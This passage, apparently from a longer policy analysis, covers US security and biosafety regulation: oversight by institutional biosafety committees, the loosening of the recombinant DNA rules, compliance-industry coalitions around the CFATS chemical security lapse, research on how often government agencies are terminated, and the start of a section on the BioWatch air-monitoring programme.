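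An earlier survey, GAO's *Role of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (1987), was more favorable. GAO sent questionnaires to all 312 registered chairs, and 261 replied. Based on these self-reports, it concluded that committees generally complied with the guidelines, although only 41% of public-sector committees had adopted emergency plans, which GAO considered compulsory, compared with 73% in the private sector.

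Undark found in 2022 that NIH did not audit biosafety committees. Jessica Tucker, then a senior official in NIH's science policy office, said that auditing "isn't really our role as a funder". Institutions therefore had reason to think that a lax committee would go unnoticed.

The chance of a penalty rose at Virginia Tech in about 2007, when NIH decided that the university's committee was not working properly and made it re-evaluate all the relevant research on campus. Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist who had just joined, recalled that researchers were used to "minimal review, rubber-stamping". He later chaired the committee while he was seeking tenure, and he sometimes had to tell senior scientists that their work was not safe enough. He depended on such people for promotion, which gave him a career reason to approve their experiments, whereas the blame asymmetry described for national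 officials encourages caution.

Overall, the system is uneven, and most of its documented failures are failures to review. But much of the evidence is more than 15 years old, and it would not capture excess caution that keeps scientists from applying.

### How the recombinant DNA rules loosened

The committees date from a scare over gene splicing, and the way that scare ended is the best evidence that laboratory rules can loosen when the assessed danger falls. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, Janet Mertz and others at Stanford University worked out how to insert foreign DNA into *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. In 1974 a panel led by Berg warned in *Science* that some of the new molecules could be hazardous and asked colleagues to postpone the riskiest experiments. One fear was that bacteria engineered to resist antibiotics would escape. In February 1975 scientists and a few lawyers and officials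 met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to agree on how the work could resume.

In June 1976, NIH issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research that banned some experiments and required others to take place in expensive high-containment laboratories or in bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab. No one had been harmed, and the rules rested on conjecture about what might happen.

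In June 1977, infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used. They concluded that it lacked so many traits of a dangerous germ that adding a foreign gene would not make it cause an epidemic. NIH scientists led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin then tried a deliberately worrying experiment. They put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected.

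| Date | What NIH did |
|---|---|
| June 1976 | Issued the guidelines, with outright bans and strict containment |
| December 1978 | Lowered many containment requirements and exempted some experiments |
| January 1980 | Moved most K-12 experiments to the lowest containment level |
| By 1982 | Exempted most K-12 work and lifted the remaining outright bans |

Molecular biologists, who bore the burden of the rules, pushed hardest to relax them. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 warning but soon became one of the loudest critics of the restrictions. Scientific organisations also helped defeat a bill by Senator Edward Kennedy that would have given an independent commission power over genetic engineering. In 1981 the biologists David Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines voluntary. NIH refused, so the rules stayed binding on the institutions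 it funded, though they now covered far less.

Those who judged the danger to be small often wanted to do the experiments themselves, as critics said at the time. David Clem, a Cambridge, Massachusetts, city councillor, objected in 1976 that NIH was both funding and regulating the research. The historian Susan Wright has argued that the scientific consensus focused on the narrow question of whether one weakened strain could start an epidemic, and gave less attention to other hazards. The later record supports the scientists. GAO noted in 1987 that the work's safety record was considered exemplary and that much of it no longer needed prior review.

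Several things made loosening easier here than at the airport checkpoint. The benefits went to a small, organised profession with the expertise to argue its case. NIH could amend its guidelines without asking Congress. Researchers could test the danger by feeding bacteria to mice, whereas no experiment can show that terrorists have lost interest in small knives. Some of the people who had raised the alarm were now withdrawing their warnings, which made the decision much safer for the officials who signed it.

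The committees continued after the fears that led to their creation had faded. By 1987, 60% of the committees GAO surveyed still reviewed only recombinant DNA work. The rest had also taken on areas such as infectious diseases, hazardous chemicals or radioactive materials. Congress was by then asking whether the committees could vet the release of engineered organisms into the environment, after a researcher at Montana State University carried out such a release without his committee's approval. The committees were poorly prepared to review these releases. Although 45% of chairs thought it important to have an ecologist, only one committee had one.

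Keeping the committees may have been sensible, since universities need someone to check their work with dangerous germs, and the rules themselves had been relaxed as the threat declined. NIH has also continued to reduce the committees' duties. In 2018 it proposed that they stop reviewing matters such as consent forms for gene-transfer trials, because drug regulators or human-subjects boards already reviewed them.

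### What NIH is changing now

Hammond's complaint about secrecy eventually led to something like the remedy he wanted. Since 1 June 2025 NIH has posted the names of every registered committee's members, and it expects institutions to post the minutes of new meetings online as soon as the committee approves them. This makes it much easier to spot a committee that never meets, but it doesn't reveal experiments that nobody dared to propose. If publicity changes committees' behaviour at all, it will therefore probably make them more cautious.

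In September 2025, four months after an executive order on biological research, NIH (2025) launched its Biosafety Modernization Initiative. It held six regional listening sessions, and on 19 August 2026 it published a draft policy to replace guidelines that date back to 1976. The draft, in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), would loosen some rules and tighten others.

| Subject | Current rule | Draft policy | Direction |
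|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Recombinant or synthetic genetic material | Also natural germs that cause human disease, toxins and prions | Tighter |
| Engineered plants | Some experiments need committee approval | Not covered | Looser |
| Lower-risk experiments | Full committee must approve | One member or a small group may approve | Looser |
| Lowering containment | NIH must approve every case | Committee may approve for risk group 2, and for higher groups where NIH has agreed before | Looser |
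| Incident reports | Public on request | Institution must post them online | Tighter |

The change to containment decisions would partly remove the ratchet in the present rules. For specified types of work, the change to lower-risk experiments would allow the kind of shortcut that surveys in the 2000s counted as a violation. That could be a sensible correction or a concession to bad practice, depending on whether committees refer harder cases to the full membership, as the draft allows.

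The draft would keep the threat to an institution's funding, but it would also set up a national centre where institutions could confidentially report near misses. NIH promises not to use these reports for enforcement unless the incident released something into the environment or infected a laboratory worker. Institutions could then learn from small mistakes without risking their grants, which would weaken one motive for excess caution.

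The wider scope is harder to judge. Committees that already review natural germs voluntarily would notice little difference, but others, some with no full-time staff, would have much more work. In March 2026, while NIH was still preparing the draft, ABSA International (2026), the professional body for biosafety specialists, urged it to remove duplicate requirements and check how the new policy would interact with existing regulations.

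NIH is accepting comments on the draft until 19 October 2026. The policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version. Until then, the committees will keep working under the current guidelines, last revised in April 2024.

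## Compliance industries and coalitions that profit from security rules

NIH's draft policy would bring natural germs and toxins under committee review, and companies that sell such reviews would probably get more business from it. Most security rules create paid work, such as putting up fences, making scanners, training guards and auditing paperwork, and the suppliers who do this work form a rule's compliance industry. If they defend the rule and nobody organises against it, it could outlast the danger that prompted it, even if no official fears being blamed for lifting it.

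### How a rule acquires defenders

The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake will organise more easily than a large group whose members each have little. In the large group, everyone hopes that someone else will do the work. Security spending often divides people into two such groups.

If 100 million taxpayers pay for the invented $50 million rule and ten contractors carry it out, each taxpayer pays 50 cents a year. Each contractor takes in $5 million and, at a 10% margin, makes a profit of $500,000. At a yearly attack chance of 0.1%, the rule's net cost to the public is $30 million a year, six times the contractors' combined profit. In principle, the taxpayers could pay the contractors double their lost profit to give up the rule and still come out $20 million ahead, but hardly anyone will write to Congress over 50 cents, while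 any of the contractors could afford a lobbyist.

The economist George Stigler built a theory of regulation to predict which of many competing interest groups would win over a regulator, as Yandle explains in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999). Sam Peltzman then pointed out that no group can get everything it wants, because regulators have to balance competing demands and so serve at least part of the public interest. A rule that costs each person 50 cents may therefore survive for decades, while one that delays millions of air travellers, as the shoe rule did, gives politicians a reason to attack it.

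### Bootleggers and Baptists

Contractors can't easily tell the public that a rule should stay because they profit from it. The economist Bruce Yandle explained how they defend such rules without saying so. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body where he reviewed proposed regulations, and he expected to teach the regulators some economics. Yandle recalled in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that many of them already knew it. He was more surprised that firms did not always oppose costly rules and were occasionally afraid that he would succeed in getting rid of them.

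Yandle named his explanation after laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they closed their legal competitors for a day. Regulators were content too, since the laws were easy to administer. Yandle concluded that reformers could rarely expect full-scale deregulation while both groups were on the same side.

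By 1999 Bruce Yandle had refined his "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to say that social regulation lasts when both groups demand it. Baptists supply the public argument and watch over enforcement, and bootleggers put some of their profits into politics. He also suggested looking at a rule's details to see the bootleggers' interests. They would back a ban on Sunday sales but not one on Sunday drinking. His favourite example was the 1977 Clean Air Act amendments, which required costly scrubbers at every new coal-fired power plant, including those that burned clean coal. Producers of dirty coal in the eastern United States and most environmental groups welcomed the requirement.

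Odd details can have innocent causes, however. When Econlib (2014) recommended the theory, a reader replied that governments may restrict the sale of alcohol because a ban on drinking would be harder to enforce. Similarly, a security rule may require a particular machine at every checkpoint because the manufacturer lobbied for it, or because the agency found it easier to check for a machine than to measure security. Yandle himself listed ease of enforcement among the regulators' motives.

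Yandle later expanded the theory in a book with the economist Adam Smith. Rick Reviews Books' *Economist Adam Smith Describes How 'Bootleggers & Baptists' Cooperate* (2014) describes the two groups as working together "wittingly or unwittingly". This is realistic, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a lack of contact between the groups does not count against it. Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* criticizes the 1983 article for leaving out voters. That is nearly right, since Yandle mentions them as people who may discover that a rule costs them more than it gives them, but gives them little other role. The working paper *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) tests the theory against its author's career in government and finds the pattern everywhere, although the moral arguments that win can vary greatly between administrations.

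Security rules always have sincere supporters, since anyone who fears an attack can be one. It is harder to tell whether the groups that profit from the rules have any effect on them.

### Why firms defend a rule they once opposed

Firms that must obey a rule may also come to defend it. In another invented example, a rule makes every chemical plant install $2 million of fences and cameras and spend $100,000 a year on running them. If investors expect a 10% return, financing the equipment costs $200,000 a year, so the rule adds $300,000 to the yearly cost of a new plant. An existing plant has already bought its equipment and can't sell it, so repealing the rule would save it only the $100,000 a year in running costs.

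Suppose also that the threat of new competitors holds prices down. Existing plants can then raise their prices enough for each to take in up to $300,000 more a year, because a newcomer would lose money at any smaller increase.

| | Yearly cost the plant avoids if there is no rule | Extra yearly income from higher prices | Yearly gain from having the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing plant, before it buys the equipment | $300,000 | up to $300,000 | zero at best |
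| Existing plant, after it buys the equipment | $100,000 | up to $300,000 | up to $200,000 |

The same company can therefore oppose the rule when Congress first debates it and defend it five years later, even if nobody there has changed their mind about terrorism. The company's advantage from the rule is larger if the rule is stricter for newcomers, as Yandle said environmental rules often were. It shrinks if imports set the price or if the fences need replacing.

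A firm might also come to support a rule it had opposed because the rule turned out to be cheaper or more useful than it expected. One way to distinguish this from seeking an advantage over rivals is to ask whether the firm would still want the useful part of the rule if its rivals did not have to comply.

### What would count as proof

Showing that someone profits from a rule is easy, but showing that their lobbying kept it in place requires evidence that they asked for that particular rule, that its renewal was in real doubt, and that officials would have decided differently without them. A rule kept in place by lobbying may still have been worth keeping.

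The usual evidence doesn't establish whether manufacturers of airport scanners influence security spending. GovWin IQ's *Department of Homeland Security FY 2026 Budget Request Highlights* (2025), written for companies that sell to the government, lists $215 million for the system that screens passengers' bags at checkpoints, $182 million more than the year before. That gives the manufacturers a strong motive, but it is only an inference that they influenced the request, or that the TSA would have asked for less without them. American lobbying disclosures don't show this either, because a firm reports its total spending for the quarter and lists the issues it raised, without saying how much it spent on each. Manufacturers can also profit when a rule ends. When the department stopped requiring passengers to remove their shoes, it credited new technology, which manufacturers sell.

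The TSA dropped its plan to allow small knives on planes after airlines and unions objected, which is evidence that organised opposition can preserve a rule. But the objectors were not selling anything that the ban required, so the case offers little evidence about whether profit keeps security rules in place.

### The chemical facility standards

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) are a better test, because the regulated companies publicly asked Congress to keep regulating them. Congress authorised the programme in 2006, after years of worry that terrorists might steal dangerous chemicals or attack the plants that held them. The law had a sunset clause, meaning it would expire on a set date unless Congress renewed it. The first authorisation lasted three years, according to Johnson's *Overcoming a stalemate*. Congress then extended it four times, the last in July 2020,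 according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, ran the programme. GAO's *Chemical Security* (2026) explains that CISA had classed about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk. Each of these had to write a security plan that met 18 standards on matters such as fences, access and computer security, and to check workers and unescorted visitors against the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies cannot see. CISA aimed to inspect each facility every two years.

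On 25 July 2023, two days before the authority was due to expire, the House voted 409–1 for a two-year extension. The next day Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any single senator can block. Peters named Dow, BASF, Lubrizol and Brenntag among the companies that supported renewal, along with the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and trade associations for chemical makers, chemical distributors, refiners, farm suppliers and fertiliser producers (Congressional Record, 2023, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024*).

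Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. He said that the committee responsible had held no hearing since the programme's last renewal on whether it worked, and that plants had fences before 2001 because their insurers insisted on them. He also made a version of the fixed-cost argument, telling the Senate that big businesses often like regulation because it is a barrier to new companies. He cited large banks, which can afford more compliance officers than a local bank can.

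Paul nevertheless offered to let the programme continue if the Senate attached his Duplication Scoring Act, which would have required a check of every new bill for overlap with existing programmes. Peters refused, saying that the bill was unrelated and that several committees had concerns about it. Paul then blocked the extension, and the authority expired. CISA's *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security* tells companies that since 28 July 2023 the agency has been unable to inspect plants, make companies report their chemicals or hold them to their security plans.

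Nobody in this debate claimed that the threat had fallen. CISA's last documented risk assessment for the sector dates from 2015, and a newer draft has been on hold while the current administration reviews the order behind it. The lapse shows that organised support from the regulated industry was not enough to keep a rule, but it is not a case of a rule loosening because the assessed threat fell.

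### What the companies wanted

Six months later the same trade groups were still campaigning. *No end in sight for lapse of US chemical anti-terrorism program* (Greenwood, 2024) notes that this was awkward for them. At their briefing, the head of the American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers, which more often warns of too much regulation, called the programme effective, reasonable and good value.

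The fixed-cost argument would explain the change of role. Peters had warned that if the programme lapsed, new high-risk facilities would not have to invest in extra security. In HS Today's *CFATS Expiration*, CISA estimated that at least 180 more facilities had acquired dangerous chemicals in the first four months after the lapse. CISA was an interested party because it wanted its programme back, and some of those facilities may not have competed with the companies that were lobbying.

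The companies gave different reasons. They had lost the watchlist checks, which had covered about 300 new names a day. Some fertiliser companies could not take on new distributors because the distributors needed a security clearance that CISA could no longer give. The companies also feared that states would write their own rules, and in January 2024 a Nebraska senator introduced a bill that would have required certain plants to comply with the lapsed federal standards. Avoiding 50 sets of state rules is also a private benefit, but it doesn't depend on keeping rivals out.

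GAO's interviews, published in September 2026, support the companies' account. Representatives of three trade associations and six companies all named the loss of vetting as the biggest problem since the lapse. A company that wanted the rule only to burden its rivals would have no reason to miss the checks. However, GAO warns that it spoke to too few companies to generalise, and companies are unlikely to mention market share to government auditors.

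The American Chemistry Council, which had lobbied to restore CFATS, supports loosening another chemical rule. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tightened its requirements for preventing chemical accidents at more than 11,000 facilities. The New Lede's *Proposed EPA rollbacks would put communities at greater risk for chemical disasters* reports that most of the new measures would take effect in 2027, but the EPA now proposes to drop or change most of them and expects this to save over $200 million a year. In supporting the rollback, the council cites a record low number of unplanned releases among its members.

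One trade association thus defended a rule its members had already bought equipment for and opposed one whose costs they had yet to pay. This fits the fixed-cost argument, but the companies may simply have found CFATS more useful, since it gave them the watchlist checks.

The EPA rule also shows that a compliance industry needs time to form. The 2024 version required outside audits, which would have created a market for auditors. Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* explains that the EPA has proposed abolishing this requirement or limiting it to facilities with two or more reportable accidents in five years. It also reports that the agency tightened the rules in 2017, loosened them in 2019 and tightened them again in 2024. Because the rules changed so often, few auditors will have built a business on any one version.

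There is little record of such suppliers taking part in the debate over CFATS. 3E, which sells compliance services to chemical companies, published an article on the campaign to restore the programme. The article is a sign of interest, but not evidence that 3E influenced the debate.

### Why one senator was enough

Nearly everyone in Congress supported the coalition. Under a permanent law, Paul would have needed a majority to repeal the standards. Because the law had a sunset clause, the supporters instead had to get a bill through both chambers by a fixed date, and Paul only had to slow it down. The Senate could have overcome his objection with a full debate and vote, but that would have taken days. Senators were in the middle of the annual defence bill, and their August recess was about to begin.

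The expiry date also mattered. *CFATS and Congress* (2023), on the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News, points out that the House bill originally set the next expiry for 30 September 2025, the end of the government's financial year. Supporters could then have added further extensions to the spending bills that Congress has to pass around that time. The version that reached the Senate ran only to 27 July 2025, according to a letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023). Even if Paul had let it through, the programme would have faced another deadline in midsummer.

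The companies also had nothing to offer Paul. He wanted to change how Congress handles every bill, and the burden would have fallen on Senate committees with no stake in chemical plants. He didn't have to worry much about blame either, because if an attack followed, he could say that he had offered to let the programme continue and that Peters had refused.

The coalition may still have helped to win the four earlier extensions, although Congress might have passed them anyway because nearly everyone liked the programme. In 1983 Yandle listed legislators' voting rules among the factors that affect how much regulation there is. The CFATS case suggests that those rules can matter more than the size of the coalition.

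### After the lapse

Congress has not restored the CFATS authority. Funding continued at first, and CISA kept its CFATS staff on other chemical security work. The agency was an interested party as well, and its post about the lapse described its employees as "fighting for the reauthorization of CFATS". It also expanded ChemLock, a voluntary programme that had offered companies free advice and assessments since 2021.

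Then the organisation shrank too. The fiscal 2026 budget request proposed eliminating CFATS funding. Chemical Facility Security News (2026) predicted in January that some of the money would survive because Congress would probably carry the old spending levels forward for the full year. By then, according to GAO, the number of people working on chemical security had fallen from 214 at the end of September 2024 to 52 a year later. CISA has since cut most of ChemLock's on-site assessments.

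In its September 2026 report, GAO recommended that CISA find a way for companies to voluntarily check workers against the watchlist. The checks had cost the government about $500,000 a year. Over about eight years they covered some 500,000 people and found 13 on the list, or roughly $300,000 per match. Whether that is good value depends on how dangerous those 13 people were, which GAO does not say. The Department of Homeland Security rejected the recommendation, noting that the legal framework for the checks had expired with the programme.

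CISA has never assessed how the lapse affected security at the plants. GAO asked for the old inspection records and found that CISA no longer kept them in a form reliable enough to analyse.

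## How often government agencies and programmes are ended

CISA's chemical security team lost three quarters of its staff in a year, although political scientists long believed that government bodies rarely close. In the 1960s Anthony Downs argued that the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to close, because it has had longer to build support among the people it serves. If he was right, security programmes could outlast the threats behind them simply because the organisations running them tend to last.

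Researchers can measure how often agencies and programmes are ended by using the termination hazard, which is the chance that one still operating at a given age is ended in the next year. To find the average hazard for agencies, they divide the number that ended by the number of agency-years, the total years that all the agencies existed. If a researcher follows ten agencies for 20 years and four close at the end of that time, there are four closures in 200 agency-years, an average hazard of 2% a year.

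### Two counts that disagree

The best-known early count is by the political scientist Herbert Kaufman, in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). He found that of about 175 federal organisations that existed in 1923, only 27 had gone by 1973. That is about 15% in 50 years, or 0.3% a year. At that rate, it would take more than two centuries for half of them to disappear.

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) reports that 251 of 426 US government agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by the end of 1997. Lewis tracked them through the official directory of the US government, which lists defunct agencies in an appendix. His article puts the share that ended at 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* gave when it reported his findings. His data cover 6,550 agency-years, so on average 3.8% of the agencies ended each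 year, more than ten times Kaufman's rate. At that rate, half of the agencies would end within about 18 years.

The main reason for the gap is that the agencies Kaufman tracked had already survived to 1923. He missed every agency that closed before then and every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. Suppose, for example, that a government has founded ten agencies a year for a century, and that five of each ten close after five years while the other five never close. A researcher who lists the agencies that exist today will find 500 permanent ones and 25 short-lived ones. After 50 years, she will find that 25 have closed and report that 95% of agencies survive, even though half of the agencies the government founds last only five years. She will have missed more than 200 others that opened and closed in the meantime.

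Kaufman also looked only at executive departments. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010) add in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* that many of the organisations he studied performed core state functions, which governments rarely abandon.

Lewis's sample has the opposite bias, towards young agencies, because it contains none older than 52 years. He warned that he could not draw direct conclusions about agencies created before 1946. His figure is still the better guide to what happens after a scare, because the bodies that governments set up in response are new.

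Boin and colleagues studied the 63 federal bodies that started work in Franklin Roosevelt's first term, from 1933 to 1936, in response to the Depression. By 2007, 16 were left.

| Study | Agencies followed | Ended | Share | Average hazard a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | About 175 alive in 1923, to 1973 | 27 | 15% | 0.3% |
| Lewis | 426 created from 1946 to 1997 | 251 | 59% | 3.8% |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 created from 1933 to 1936, to 2007 | 47 | 75% | 2.5% |

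Later research has mostly supported Lewis. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Organizational Demography*, compared 11 studies and found that an average of 54% of the organisations ended during the period studied. They put the yearly rate at about 1.5%, ranging from 0.4% to 3.1%. They calculated these rates by dividing the share that ended by the length of the study, which understates the rate when some agencies were founded during the study. This method turns Lewis's 59% into 1.2% a year, because it treats an agency founded in 1990 as if it had existed since 1946.

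Glor (2013) reviewed mortality studies of companies, non-profit bodies and public organisations. She expected companies to have the highest death rates, but found the highest average in the US federal government. The reliability of this comparison depends on the definition of death, which is much clearer for a company than for a government office.

### What counts as an ending

In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress closed the Bureau of Mines within three months, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs. The same Congress ended the National Biological Service as a separate agency, but most of its staff and work moved to the US Geological Survey. Both closures meet Lewis's definition of a termination, although the Bureau of Mines is too old for his count.

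He counted an agency as ended if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed, even when some staff and work carried on. He did not count a change of name alone, or an agency that moved whole into a larger one. Boin and colleagues counted mergers and splits as endings. Kuipers and colleagues describe a broader approach that records every structural change politicians impose. On that approach, a Dutch agency's change of name from Air Traffic Security to Air Traffic Control Netherlands in 1998 can count as the end of one form and the start of another.

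Whether a study counts agencies or their functions matters a great deal for security. Carpenter and Lewis (2004) mention in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that the creation of the Drug Enforcement Administration ended four other law enforcement agencies. A count of agencies would record four terminations and one creation, which could suggest that the government was cutting back, although it had only moved its drug enforcement into a single agency.

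Lewis does not say how many of his 251 terminated agencies left their work to a successor. If two thirds did, only 84 ended outright, or 20% of all the agencies he studied, and the average hazard falls from 3.8% to about 1.3% a year. That would still be four times Kaufman's rate. Lewis accepts that the federal government rarely gives up an activity once a law has authorised it, so his results are much weaker evidence about how often powers end than about how often agencies do. Security rules could therefore be easier to tighten than to loosen even if the agencies that enforce them are often abolished.

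### How politicians learn which agencies to close

An average yearly risk of closure also doesn't show how the risk changes with age. Of the New Deal bodies, 54% lasted no more than 12 years, while those that survived their early decades tended to last a very long time. If the risk had been a steady 2.5% a year, half would still have been open after 27 years.

Downs argued that an agency's risk of being ended is highest at birth and falls as the agency gains supporters. Other theorists held that politicians design agencies to resist their opponents, so the risk should start low and rise as the coalition that built the agency breaks up. Carpenter and Lewis proposed a third explanation, in which politicians have to learn from experience whether an agency works well.

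In their model, a politician creates an agency without knowing how often it will fail at its job or act against her wishes. Such events are rare, each costs her something when it becomes public, and she knows how much trouble the average agency causes. She keeps a running tally:

tally = (losses from this agency so far) − (average agency's yearly losses) × (agency's age)

She closes the agency the first time the tally rises above a barrier:

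barrier = (cost of closing the agency) + (value of waiting to learn more)

The second part of the barrier exists because she can't easily undo a closure. An agency that has had one bad year may only have been unlucky, so she does better to accept some losses beyond the cost of closing it before she acts.

Suppose the average agency does her 1 unit of harm a year and the barrier is 10. One agency has scandals that do 4 units of harm in its second year, 7 in its fourth and 6 in its fifth. Its tally is 4 − 2 = 2 after two years, 11 − 4 = 7 after four and 17 − 5 = 12 after five, so she closes it. A second agency does her no harm for 20 years, so its tally is −20. A single disaster would have to do more than 30 units of harm for her to close it.

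An agency's risk of being ended rises at first and later falls. Nearly all agencies survive their first months because nobody has learned anything about them yet. The risk then rises as the bad ones are identified, and falls once most of those have gone. Some agencies never reach the point at which they would be ended.

Carpenter and Lewis do not discuss an awkward implication of their model for security agencies. The tally rises only with bad news, so if a danger disappears, the agency that guards against it will have fewer failures to report, and its record will improve as its usefulness declines. A politician who followed this rule would close agencies that had failed and keep agencies that were no longer needed, even if she neither feared blame nor took money from a lobby.

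To test the model, Carpenter and Lewis removed temporary agencies and some others from Lewis's data. That left 398 agencies, of which 227 (57%) had ended. The plain estimate of the hazard, or the risk that a surviving agency is ended, peaks about five years after creation. It has a second bump at 28 years, probably because there are few agencies of that age. Their fitted curves put the peak somewhere between five and 12 years, and they favour 12 in their conclusion.

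There is fairly strong evidence that an agency's risk of being ended falls after its early years, though weaker evidence that the risk rises first. In the version of the analysis that makes the fewest assumptions, the difference in risk between the first and fifth years is significant only at about the 10% level. But Downs's view that agencies are most at risk when they are created is poorly supported in every version.

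They also found that agencies were less likely to end when the federal deficit was high, although most people would expect a government short of money to close more of them. They argue that a high deficit makes closure harder because the government must first spend money on severance pay, relocation and favours to the agency's supporters, while any savings come later. They estimated that an agency would be over 15 percentage points more likely to reach the age of 50 if deficits were large throughout its existence.

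The evidence that deficits make closures more likely is weaker than the evidence that the risk of closure rises and then falls as an agency ages. When Carpenter and Lewis allowed for the number of new agencies created each year, the effect of the deficit shrank, and in one of their three models it was no longer significant. Kuipers and colleagues list one later study in which budget pressure made closures more likely and two in which it made no difference.

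### Party turnover and performance

Lewis attributed closures mainly to an agency's opponents eventually winning an election. He found that the hazard of closure was about 67% higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency was founded. It was also about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress as when control was divided. The largest increase, 236%, occurred when an agency was founded while one party controlled both branches and the other party later controlled both.

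Agencies that Congress created by law were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action, which presidents can undo on their own.

The political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell found a similar pattern among programmes, which can end while the agency that runs them continues. They followed 2,059 federal domestic programmes from 1971 to 2003. A programme was more likely to end if the parties' strength in Congress had shifted since it was enacted.

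The New Deal is a large exception. Boin and colleagues found that 83% of the bodies that ended did so while the Democrats, who had created them, held both the presidency and Congress. Many closed in the 1930s and 1940s, before any Republican had the chance to end them. The eight bodies set up to provide relief lasted about eight years on average, compared with 31 for the rest. This looks like a government closing emergency bodies as the emergency passed, contrary to the ratchet thesis, though the Second World War was also a reason to reorganise.

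Results from other countries and periods are also mixed. In the comparison by Kuipers and colleagues, five of the eight studies that tested political turnover found that it shortened agencies' lives, and three found no effect. Only one of five studies found that agencies fared worse under a government whose politics differed from their creator's.

These studies show that turnover helps predict closure, at least for American agencies since 1946, but they can't show whether it predicts closure better than performance does. Neither Lewis nor Carpenter and Lewis measured how well agencies did their jobs, although failure is central to Carpenter and Lewis's model. Carpenter and Lewis hypothesised that closures follow soon after visible failures, but they didn't test this and suggested that somebody could collect data on scandals and congressional hearings.

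An agency's failure and party politics may also be hard to separate as reasons for closing it. In the early 1950s, Congress investigated improper influence over loans at the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender. Both parties agreed that something was wrong, but Democrats wanted to reorganise it under a single administrator, while Republicans wanted to abolish it. A failure may give politicians a reason to act, and their party may determine whether they repair the agency or close it.

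### Are security bodies different?

None of these studies shows whether security bodies live longer than others. Lewis's sample includes defence and foreign affairs agencies, but he reports no separate rate for them. The two foreign affairs bodies in Boin and colleagues' sample lasted 43 years on average, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern. Berry, Burden and Howell studied domestic programmes.

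Lewis found that an agency's risk of being ended was more than twice as high in wartime. He attributes this to presidents reorganising agencies to mobilise for war, so it does not show that governments shed security bodies in a crisis. Some of the agencies that ended in those years probably handed their work to larger and stronger ones.

Secrecy is one reason to expect security agencies to last longer. Carpenter and Lewis suggest that when an agency's results are hard to observe, politicians learn about the agency more slowly and its risk of termination peaks later. Much of what security agencies do is secret, as was the audit of the TSA's shoe scanners. However, nobody has tested this prediction, and a spectacular attack is a very visible failure that could end an agency that would otherwise have been safe.

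### The closures since 2025

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) is the clearest recent example of a large, old agency being closed. President Kennedy created it by executive order in 1961, when Democrats also controlled Congress, and Congress wrote it into law in 1998. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled most of its programmes, and on 1 July the State Department took over what remained, although Congress had not voted to abolish the agency.

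USAID's closure fits Lewis's findings on turnover well. One party controlled the presidency and Congress when USAID was founded, and the other party controlled both when it closed. USAID was over 60 years old, far past any peak in the risk of termination, so its age should have protected it. The 1998 law should have protected it too, but the administration emptied the agency without waiting for Congress to repeal the law. By Lewis's definition USAID has ended, although the United States still gives some foreign aid.

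The Department of Education is harder to classify. Republicans had promised for decades to abolish it. In March 2025 the department announced that it was cutting nearly half of its staff, and later that month Trump ordered his education secretary to begin closing it, but only Congress can abolish it. Carpenter and Lewis left such cases out of their study because, they argued, agencies rarely stop functioning while still formally existing, and deep budget cuts often come before a formal closure. If presidents now more often shrink agencies drastically without abolishing them, a count based on the official directory will miss many of these cases.

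Lewis's figures work out at about five closures a year from 1946 to 1997, so a few closures in a year are not in themselves a break with the past. 2025 stands out because the administration targeted large agencies and relied heavily on executive action.

These closures also do not show that agencies end when the need for them falls. The administration argued that USAID was wasteful and did not serve American interests, and nobody had reported that poverty or disease abroad had declined enough to make it unnecessary. The Department of Homeland Security has also closed the office responsible for BioWatch, its system for detecting airborne germs in American cities. Closing an office removes one defender of a programme, but another office can continue the programme.

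## BioWatch: a detection programme that outlived its evaluations

BioWatch has tested city air for biological weapons since 2003. For most of that time, scientific panels and auditors have questioned whether it would detect an attack. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tried to replace it and failed. In April 2026, Congress dismantled the DHS office that ran BioWatch, the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, and the programme moved to another agency.

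### How the system works

In 2001, letters containing anthrax infected 22 people and killed five. President George W. Bush announced BioWatch in his 2003 State of the Union address, and within 80 days DHS had air collectors in 20 metropolitan areas. According to GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015), DHS moved that fast by adapting equipment already used for other kinds of air monitoring. In 2005 it added ten more areas and put some collectors indoors in three places it considered high-risk.

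BioWatch was meant to detect a large airborne release early enough for health officials to respond before most victims fell ill. It would probably have missed the anthrax letters, because they spread spores inside mail rooms and offices, and nearly all of BioWatch's collectors are outdoors.

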